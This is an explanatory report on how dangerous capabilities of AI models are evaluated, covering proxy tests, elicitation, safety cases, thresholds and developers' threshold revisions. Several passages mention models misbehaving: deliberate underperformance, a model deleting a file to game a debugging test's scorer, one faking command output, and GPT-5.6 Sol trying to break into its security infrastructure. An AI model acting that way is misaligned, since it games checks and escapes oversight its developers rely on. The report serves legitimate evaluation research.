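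In biology, high scores on a proxy test were not enough to show that models would help beginners do laboratory work. The test, the Virology Capabilities Test, is a set of questions about laboratory problems. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the leading model on it outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use only the web, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of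 the 76 without (6.6%).

Too few people in the trial finished to tell whether the models helped. The result is compatible with any effect from cutting the chance of finishing by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. But 73 of the 77 people with models failed, so access to models that scored highly on virology questions was clearly not enough for most people to finish.

Evaluators can make a task easier or harder. Failure is more reassuring on an easier version, with hints and no security software, because a model that can't complete it is very unlikely to succeed against a real company's network. Having defenders watching makes the task harder and success more alarming. It makes sense to run the easy version first and the more expensive, realistic one only if the model passes.

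### Three assumptions behind a reassuring result

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model. Evaluators list the ways it could cause harm, design proxy tasks and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they treat it as safe to deploy. The authors, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, point out that this conclusion depends on three assumptions:

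1. **Complete threat modelling.** The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. **Valid proxies.** A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task. This is construct validity with the emphasis on necessity.
3. **Adequate elicitation.** The evaluators got the model's full capability out of it, so a failure means that it lacks the skill.

The conclusion depends on all three assumptions. If evaluators were 90% sure of each, and the assumptions were independent, they could be only 73% sure that all three held.

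For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the assumptions, because they only have to find and elicit the capabilities that an attacker could. They can also give themselves advantages that an attacker lacks, such as a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further. Evaluators lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them.

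The assumptions are much harder to justify when the model itself is the actor. It may find a route to harm that no human would think of, or succeed without the skills that the proxy tasks test. Evaluators also can't use an attacker's skill to decide how much elicitation is enough, so they have to get close to the most that the model could ever do. The model might even underperform on purpose, which a later section covers.

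With inadequate elicitation, a test can greatly underestimate a model's capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security tasks. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it run commands, use tools and plan its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

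Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation can prove that a model has a capability but can't set an upper bound on what it can do. That seems right for a model acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators can settle for bounding what a particular kind of attacker could elicit. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss important threats or elicit too little of a model's capabilities.

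Developers also use tests to forecast what their next models will do. They look for *precursor capabilities*, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear first, and far enough ahead that a scheduled test falls in between. *Declare and Justify* finds that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously.

The paper proposes that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, and have outside experts review both. It also proposes stopping development if the reasons are inadequate. Publication would take little effort and would show where an argument is weak. The halt is far more demanding. According to the paper, nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions about autonomous harm, so applying the rule strictly to high-risk systems would stop work on them now. A regulator who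 finds that too drastic could still require publication.

### Writing the argument down

One way to declare such assumptions is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities even without safeguards. Their template divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. It also records "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. The levels run as follows:

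- **Level 0, the objective.** The system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. "Unacceptable" remains a qualitative judgement, because the authors think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably.
- **Level 1, areas of risk.** The developer divides the total into areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and argues that the list is complete and the sum acceptable. The template then follows only the cyber branch.
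- **Level 2, known and new attacks.** Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For new kinds of attack, the developer therefore relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This fails if harm spreads faster than the developer can respond, or if commercial pressure keeps a dangerous model on the market.
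- **Level 3, risk models.** Each known threat combines an actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer may miss a method that governments keep secret.
- **Level 4, proxy tasks.** The developer chooses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The claim is that the model can't raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.
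- **Level 5, adequacy of the tasks.** The challenges predict real attacks, and the pass marks separate one kind of actor from the next. To set the marks, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score without the model, ideally from an experiment. Evaluators under pressure to approve a release might choose challenges that the model does badly.
- **Level 6, the evaluation set-up.** The ways of running the test cover the ways the actor could use the model. The data analyst could ask it for advice or could build an agent that does the work, and the agent might be more capable than the analyst with a chat window.
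- **Level 7, the results.** The model scored below the threshold, and the evaluators made no material errors.
- **Final level, elicitation.** The low score doesn't come from weak effort by the evaluators or deliberate underperformance by the model. Evidence includes records of what the evaluators tried, independent review of the transcripts and the results of further training. A state might still do better with private training data that the evaluators don't have.

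Laying out the argument like this lets a critic say which claim is wrong. For example, Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" risk models at level 3, reasoning that a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. But what is easy for people isn't always easy for models. In the Google DeepMind tests from an earlier section, Gemini did much better at operational security, including evasion, than at gathering information, even though many beginners would probably find gathering information easier.

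The template also suits fewer models than it did in 2024. A developer couldn't honestly complete it for OpenAI's Astra, which the company places at its highest level for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model would have to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model will reliably behave well even though it could cause the harm. The tests at the lower levels would then measure the safeguards or the model's reliability instead of its inability to cause harm.

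### Four kinds of test

Evaluators can choose among several formats, which differ greatly in cost.

| Format | What it can show | Cost | Threat models it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether the model has the knowledge and can reason about a described problem | Low, since a program can mark the answers | Actors who lack knowledge; early screening of any model |
| Task with tools | Whether the model can carry out the steps itself | Moderate; someone has to build and maintain the practice environment | Harm by the model itself; attackers who hand the work to an agent |
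| Expert probing | What a skilled person can get out of the model, including things nobody planned to test | High per finding, because experts are scarce | Skilled attackers; threats that evaluators don't yet understand well |
| Human trial | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Highest | Uplift for a defined group, such as novices |

The main weakness of a question set is that the harm rarely consists of answering questions. A model can also guess correctly by luck, but that problem is easier to deal with. In several of the question sets that Zhang and colleagues used, the model had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. If only a fully correct selection counts, a model that guesses true or false at random gets a list of four right once in 16 tries on average, and a list of ten once in 1,024.

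In expert probing, often called red teaming, a specialist questions the model freely and follows up on anything worrying. No fixed test can do that, but two experts may reach different conclusions, and the method doesn't produce a success rate. Goemans and colleagues describe a more systematic version, in which a person supervises an automated test and gives hints or adjusts the tools to find out how little help the model needs. This would suit a threat model in which the attacker already knows how to do part of the job.

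Human trials measure uplift most directly, but their results depend on the tasks participants are given. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. Hong and colleagues, who used models of about the same generation, found no clear gain in the laboratory.

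The two findings are compatible, because a model can explain a procedure to someone who still can't carry it out by hand. In both groups of the laboratory trial, people rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Evaluators should therefore take the 4.16 figure seriously if the actor in their threat model is stuck on planning or design, but the laboratory trial is more relevant if the actor mainly lacks laboratory skill.

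In the computer-based study, only ten people worked on the written problems, and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Its finding that novices with models beat experts on three of four tests may therefore overstate the novices' advantage. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so testing a model alone can overstate what a beginner would achieve with it today, though beginners may learn to use models better.

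Human trials are rare because they take so much time, as the laboratory trial shows. Its 39 four-hour sessions amount to nearly 24,000 hours for 153 people if everyone attends, and it ran in the summer of 2025 but wasn't published until February 2026. A developer who has to decide on a release within weeks can't wait that long. It could use question sets and tool-based tasks on every model, and run a human trial when those results suggest that earlier findings about uplift may no longer hold.

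### Letting the actor fix the settings

A model's scores on the same tasks can vary widely with the tools, time and help it receives, so the threat model should determine these settings. In the cyber template, a technical non-expert has up to $1,000, several weeks, commercial models and basic AI tools. A well-resourced state can spend between $10 million and $1 billion over several years and fine-tune models on private data. A test for the state should use the best elicitation methods available, but a test for the non-expert needn't include everything a state could try.

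A team based mainly at Princeton University, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, criticizes most cyber evaluations for ignoring what attackers can do to improve an agent. The following settings matter most:

- **Internet access.** Real attackers usually have it. Evaluators often cut it off for safety, which can make the test harder than the attack. But with access, the model may simply look up a published flaw, so a success wouldn't show that it can discover new ones. Gekker and colleagues describe this dilemma. A flaw written specially for the test would resolve it, provided that the evaluators can stop the model from attacking anything outside.
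- **Number of attempts.** A login page that locks after a few failures gives the attacker little room for error. By contrast, someone who has copied a file of scrambled passwords can keep guessing in private. Wei and colleagues call the login page a "stateful" environment, because earlier actions leave a lasting effect, and the copied file "non-stateful". Evaluators have often set the number without reference to either. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI 12 for o3, while Cybench's creators allowed three.
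- **Budget.** The actor's money limits how long the agent can run and how many copies can work at once. A test that stops after a few dollars' worth of computing says little about a criminal group with $20,000.
- **Tools.** If the actor can write or download scaffolding, the evaluators should use scaffolding at least as good. The jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows required no change to the model.
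- **Further training.** Someone with a chat account can't retrain the model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and some companies let customers fine-tune their closed ones.
- **Length of conversation.** Single questions miss an actor who works with a model for days, corrects its mistakes and checks its answers against another model's. Greater length doesn't always help an agent, though. In one run of 60 rounds, the Princeton team's agent began repeating itself in round five and continued until the end.

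### What 36 dollars bought

The Princeton team measured how much some of these settings matter. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, as an agent on 36 challenges from InterCode CTF, a collection drawn from a hacking competition for high-school students. With one attempt per challenge and up to 20 rounds of interaction, it solved 58% on average.

They then imagined an attacker with eight hours on an H100, a processor for AI work, which costs less than $36. The attacker had no human expert, stronger model or outside information to help. The researchers tried five ways of spending the budget:

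1. repeating the attempt
2. allowing more rounds within each attempt
3. having the model read the record of its failure and write advice for its next attempt
4. training the model on 33 of its own successful runs on other challenges
5. having the model redesign the agent's way of working

The model's advice to itself helped most. It raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to about 81%, a gain of about 23 percentage points. Both the paper and a summary that Wei wrote for a Princeton blog give the gain in relative terms. After ten rounds of advice, the team found that an average of 6.7 of the 36 challenges remained unsolved, which also gives a success rate of 81%.

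Most of this gain seems to come from retrying. When the agent made ten attempts without advice, 7.0 challenges remained unsolved, nearly the same number. The result therefore applies to attackers who can retry unnoticed and can tell when they have succeeded. Retrying would help little against the login page that locks. An attacker facing that page has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing. The self-training run alone used 7.1 of the eight hours.

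The challenges were also easy. The same agent solved, on average, fewer than three of Cybench's 40 challenges per run, so spending $36 didn't make a weak model dangerous at hacking. The study matters because it shows that a default test can greatly underestimate what even an attacker with little money could get from the same model. The ransomware group could spend over 500 times as much and might start with a better model. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

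### Scoring whole tasks and steps

Many tests give a model one point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. Gekker and colleagues list this among the common faults, because a model that gets 90% of the way gets the same zero as one that can't start. They point to Cybench, which scores both complete solutions without guidance and the average share of sub-tasks solved. The whole-task score suits a threat model in which the AI acts alone, since a single failed step stops it. The sub-task score is better when a person could do the steps that the model can't.

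Even then, an average over sub-tasks can hide which steps a model can do, as in the previous section's comparison of two models. It can also rank the more useful model lower. In the ransomware scenario, the group's chances at the five steps were 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose Model A can do every step except the third, taking over the administrator's account, and Model B can do only that step. Neither can finish the attack alone, so both score zero on the whole task, but Model A scores 80% on the sub-tasks and Model B scores 20%. If the group does the missing steps itself, its chance of success is 10% with Model A and 21.6% with Model B (0.9 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.8). Evaluators should therefore report the score for each step and pay most attention to the bottleneck.

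In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues also tracked progress through 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without succeeded, a pattern that the completion rates had not shown. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although this difference could be due to chance. The models gave usable instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning, where DNA has to be assembled, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

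Which result matters depends on how much time the actor has. A terrorist who must finish in eight weeks resembles the trial's participants, nearly all of whom failed. Someone who can keep trying for two years might build on a faster start and eventually finish, though the trial can't show how often that would happen.

### Faults in the tasks themselves

A carefully chosen format can still contain bad tasks. Some of the faults that Gekker and colleagues catalogue make a model look more dangerous than it is. In one test based on InterCode CTF, a model wrote a command and then the output it expected, including the correct hidden text, without running the command. It had evidently seen the challenge in training. The Princeton study used the same collection, so memorisation may have raised some of its scores too.

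A memorised answer shows that the model can repeat a known attack, which is useful against computers that haven't been patched. It doesn't show that the model can find new flaws, so evaluators who care about that need new challenges or heavily disguised old ones. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a disguise is good enough if recognising the original is harder than solving the new version, but admit this is difficult to check. Changing names and numbers at random can help, as long as the model can't still recognise the original.

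Models also find shortcuts. In a debugging task, the scoring program compared the system's output with the contents of a file. The system deleted the file and output nothing, which gave it an almost perfect score. To prevent this, Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to work out every kind of output that would pass and confirm that none is easier to produce than the intended solution. This is hard to do for an open-ended task. Reading the records of successful runs is more practical, since a deleted file is easy to spot.

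Other challenges have little to do with the threat. Several evaluations have used problems from the Cyber Security Awareness Week competition, which include finding a way through a maze and navigating a tree of scrambled values. These test general computer science. A model that improves at them gets a higher "cyber" score, although it may be no more useful to an attacker.

Difficulty ratings can also be wrong. Cybench rated each challenge by how long the first human team took to solve it, and these times predicted models' results well in its collection. But some cryptography challenges require a computer to try a huge number of keys, so a team may see the solution within minutes and then wait hours for the program to finish. If a model solves such a challenge, evaluators could wrongly conclude that it can do work that takes skilled people hours of thought.

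Broken tasks create the opposite error by making models look less capable than they are. Wei and colleagues had to remove ten of InterCode's 100 challenges. Seven had network problems because some of the servers they needed no longer worked, two required the agent to look at images, which it couldn't do, and one lacked essential files. If the team had left them in, no model could have scored above 90% in that set-up. Evaluators can catch most of these problems by first having a person solve each task in the same environment with the same tools.

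## Setting thresholds and reading results against them

Suppose a model takes over the administrator's account in 15% of runs on a well-built practice network. The decision maker still has to know whether 15% is enough to delay a release. People can settle this more honestly before anyone has seen the score.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* is the maximum acceptable expected harm, for example $20 million a year from ransomware. A *capability threshold* is a level of skill, such as taking over an administrator's account in 20% of attempts.

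In principle, an evaluator can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. In the earlier ransomware scenario, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, and each success causes $500,000 of damage. To keep expected harm within $20 million a year, no more than 40 (4%) of the 1,000 attempts can succeed. The other four steps together succeed 21.6% of the time. The chance of taking over the account with the model's help can therefore rise from 10% to about 18.5% (0.04 / 0.216) before the harm exceeds the limit.

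But this figure depends on a guess about the number of criminal groups. With 200 groups instead of 100, the threshold falls to 9.3%. The groups already manage 10% without AI, so even a model that gave them no help would be over the threshold.

The argument for risk thresholds is that they are set in terms of harm, which is what people want to prevent. Risk depends on safeguards, defences and the number of attackers, so a company could release a very capable model and stay within a risk threshold by limiting access to 50 vetted customers. A capability threshold stays fixed when these factors change, so the 18.5% figure would become too strict if most companies started keeping backups that attackers couldn't reach, and too lax if the number of criminal groups doubled.

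The argument for capability thresholds is that evaluators can check them. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be measurable, tied to the threat model and, above all, easy for experts to agree on. Ease of agreement is their main reason for relying mostly on capability thresholds. Two experts who disagree about the number of ransomware groups could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model exceeds the $20 million limit, but they would agree on whether it exceeds the 18.5% capability threshold.

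It makes sense to use an estimate of risk to set a rough capability threshold, and then to test models against that threshold. The estimate can be crude, as long as someone revises the threshold when the number of attackers or the state of defences changes.

### Tripwires and limit evals

Karnofsky (2024) chooses thresholds in much this way in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A *tripwire* is a capability that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and would therefore trigger strong, possibly burdensome precautions. It is the first half of an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain precautions in place, and will delay the model if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original 2023 policy in the same terms.

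Companies had published tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, so Karnofsky proposed five criteria:

1. The capability is connected to a plausible threat model.
2. Reducing the risk could take difficult precautions. If the precautions are easy, a developer can simply take them and doesn't need a commitment.
3. Without precautions, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
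4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
5. Models might acquire the capability relatively soon.

Karnofsky's damage criterion is a rough risk threshold that he uses only to select capabilities. His six candidate capabilities include advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a catastrophic biological weapon, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. He calls the list a sketch and expects further analysis to change it.

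Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test of the capability that evaluators could in principle run and use for a key decision. For the biological tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. The eight-week laboratory trial in the previous section was a step toward such a test, but took far too long to repeat for every release.

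Evaluators therefore need tests that take less effort to run. These should be easy enough that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A model will then start to pass them before it is dangerous. This margin is useful because attackers may elicit stronger performance from a model than the evaluators did, and models improve between rounds of testing.

Suppose that a 40% success rate is dangerous, that evaluators test every six months, and that the rate doubles in that time. If evaluators set the alarm at 40%, a model that scores 39% doesn't trigger it, and its successor could reach 78% before the next test. If they set it at 20%, a model that scores 19% doesn't trigger it either, but its successor would score 38%, which is still below the danger level. However, if progress speeds up and the rate doubles every three months, that successor would score 76%.

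Anthropic found it hard to say how big the margin should be. In October 2024, it replaced its original sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the right buffer confidently (changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Dropping a number nobody could justify was reasonable, but a company under pressure to release a model can bend an informal estimate more easily than a fixed number.

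### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate and a model fails in all 30 runs. The evaluators can't conclude that its success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no run succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 9.5% for 30 runs and about 3% for 100 runs. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluators would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound.

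As with the insider at the water company, whether 3% is reassuring depends on how often the actor can try. An employee who is dismissed after one failure gets a single attempt, but a criminal group with an automated system might make 50. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the group has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

| Runs, all of them failures | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for 50 attempts |
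|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 1,422 | 0.2% | 10% |

To show that an actor has at most a 10% chance of success, evaluators need 29 straight failures if the actor gets one attempt, as the employee does, and 1,422 if the actor gets 50, as the criminals do. A test with 100 runs is therefore more than enough for the employee, but it has far too few runs for the criminals.

The calculation for 50 attempts also assumes that a failure doesn't make the next attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose instead that the model always succeeds against one company in 50 and never against the others. Fifty attempts on one randomly chosen company then have only a 2% chance of at least one success, while one attempt on each of 50 randomly chosen companies has about a 64% chance. For the same reason, 100 runs on a single practice network provide little evidence about other networks.

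A decision rule has to specify whether the observed rate or the upper bound must be below the threshold. If the upper bound must be below 10%, a model with no successes in 30 runs passes. One success raises the bound to about 15%, so the model fails, even though its observed rate is only 3.3%. This rule is cautious, but with 30 runs it would reject a model with a true rate of 2% about 45% of the time. A developer confident in its model should do more runs.

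The same arithmetic applies to propensities. In September 2026, OpenAI reported tests of whether its models would try to break into surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not give the number of runs in its announcement. Astra's true rate could be as high as 9.5% if there were 30 runs, but only about 0.1% if there were 3,000. The result is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol under these conditions, but it doesn't show how rare the behaviour is in Astra.

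### How developers word their thresholds

Developers' published thresholds seldom include a success rate. Most describe an actor, a harm and the model's contribution to it. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical.

| Threshold | Actor | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1, for known types of weapon | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in obtaining and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
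| Anthropic's CB-2, for novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Expertise that the team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | Attackers in general | Removing existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks at scale |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Possibly the model alone | Developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal |

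Google DeepMind's equivalent is the *critical capability level*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no protections. A model that reaches such a level can still be safe to release if its protections work.

OpenAI's Critical level best meets Gekker and colleagues' requirements because experts can usually agree on whether an exploit works, though they could still argue about how many systems count as "many". Anthropic's CB-1 is harder to apply because two experts could accept that a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 4% to 6% and still disagree about whether this is significant help.

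CB-2 has a clear baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but testing it requires a comparison with some of the world's scarcest specialists. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, points out how much that conclusion depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026.

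There is also a wide gap between a science graduate copying a known weapon and a funded team inventing a new one. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* reports that Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 in this gap, above CB-1 and below CB-2, but introduced protective measures in response to both thresholds. The post proposes intermediate levels so that outsiders can follow such decisions. This would help, provided each new level has a test that distinguishes it from the next.

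The two companies' ratings for cyberattacks are not comparable. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, while OpenAI and Google still tested for them.

### How Anthropic rewrote two thresholds

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 judged the company's models against thresholds for novel weapons and AI research that it had rewritten since February.

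Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set a threshold for novel weapons that covered models that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has instead required that a model could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier today, and it has included weapons capable of damage comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic said the change would make the threshold better track the threat model of concern. The new wording fits the method in earlier sections because it identifies the bottleneck.

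However, according to the August report, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The models may therefore have met the old threshold's requirement for the model's contribution. It is less clear that they would have crossed that threshold as a whole, because it also required a more destructive weapon.

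In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A team that already has a leading specialist might use a model to finish in one year instead of four. The model would not have replaced anyone, so the new wording could fail to cover this case.

The threshold for AI research concerns models that speed up the development of better models, which could bring on every other danger faster than people can prepare. Anthropic has had more trouble defining it:

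- **February 2026:** A model crosses the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.
- **April 2026:** After readers found this ambiguous, Anthropic specified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities and not twice the productivity of researchers.
- **July 2026:** The threshold can be crossed in two ways. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, progress could double, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with further acceleration likely if the trend continues.

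Anthropic gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, the combined "effective scaleup" is 9×. Fitting two such years of progress into one would give 9 × 9 = 81×. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, for instance if they spend most of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments.

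The July revision also settled how to treat cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose that progress would have fallen from 9× to 3× a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9×. The tools have doubled the pace, because they fit two years of progress at the slower rate into one, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowing and the acceleration might continue to cancel out. That is a fair reading of the trend, but if the slowdown came from a temporary shortage of chips, progress could jump when the shortage ended, without the threshold having been crossed beforehand.

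The threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, is meant to be an early warning. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says it worries most about an effective scaleup of 10³ to 10¹⁰ in a year. At the example rate of 9× a year, that would be about three to ten years of progress in one year, compared with two at the threshold.

Mowshowitz thinks the new wording for AI research is harder to parse but acceptable. He objects more broadly that a developer should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular crossing shouldn't count, and should need very strong reasons to change the rules when a model is about to cross one. He is right that an if-then commitment is worth little if the developer can rewrite the condition. But threat models improve, and a developer shouldn't have to keep a definition it knows is faulty. It could assess the next model under both the old and new wording,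 so that readers can see whether the change affected the result.

### When a model succeeds on every test

Success on a quick test is weak evidence of danger, and it gets weaker as harmless models improve. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, that all of these succeed on the test, and that 30% of the harmless ones do too. If a model fails, it is harmless. If it succeeds, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 10% to 27% (0.1 / 0.37). Once every harmless model also succeeds, the chance stays at 10% after a success.

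In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for AI research then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August it was even less confident. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The statement was about Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and had no plans to release.

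One response is to build a harder test. Mowshowitz describes CoBench, which consists of past technical problems at Anthropic that people have solved. The model has to find each problem's root cause, and Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably diagnose. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff.

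CoBench can again distinguish between models, and experts can debate a specific mark, 85%. But diagnosing a known problem is only part of research, and a model that scores 85% might still be poor at choosing what to work on.

Another response is to rely more on expert judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February report, drew on material that ordinary readers don't have: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

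A developer can also take the precautions without proof that they are necessary. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against weapons misuse for Claude Opus 4 after the model's test results improved, although it was uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold. Unnecessary protections inconvenience some legitimate users, while waiting for proof could leave a dangerous model unprotected for months. The argument for acting without proof is weaker when the precaution is to stop development altogether, because a false alarm then does much more harm.

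### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed the precautionary approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

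In response to this uncertainty, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitoring of its reasoning for risky actions. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The company designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after its first statement.

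When a model reaches the maximum score on a standard test, evaluators can build a new version with newer material. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws, but the result was hard to interpret because the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than Sol on this version and, while working on it, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

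Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, opening a single file let the attack escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer.

Meeting either of two conditions is sufficient for Critical. These results support the first, which concerns exploits for unknown flaws, better than the second, which concerns planning and carrying out whole attacks. However, the first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described expert-led attacks on only one browser and one operating system. An outsider can't tell from this how many other systems Astra could have broken into. The designation still seems right, because both targets are among the better-defended software in wide use.

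OpenAI still released the model after it reached Critical, but had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That requirement is a risk threshold without a number. Part of OpenAI's evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), compared with 59% for Sol.

The number of attempts matters here too. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would get past the refusals at least once 59% of the time. If OpenAI detected him and closed his account after two attempts, his chance would be 16%. He would also have to get past the separate classifiers that check for misuse, so neither figure shows how often a real attack would succeed. To estimate that, evaluators would have to test the refusals, classifiers and account bans together, against someone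 who keeps trying.

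## Measuring whether a model helps non-experts plan mass-casualty attacks

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns whether a model gives people with basic technical training significant help with a chemical or biological weapon. To judge this, evaluators have to know what the same people could do without the model. An *uplift trial* provides that comparison by giving the model to some participants and not others.

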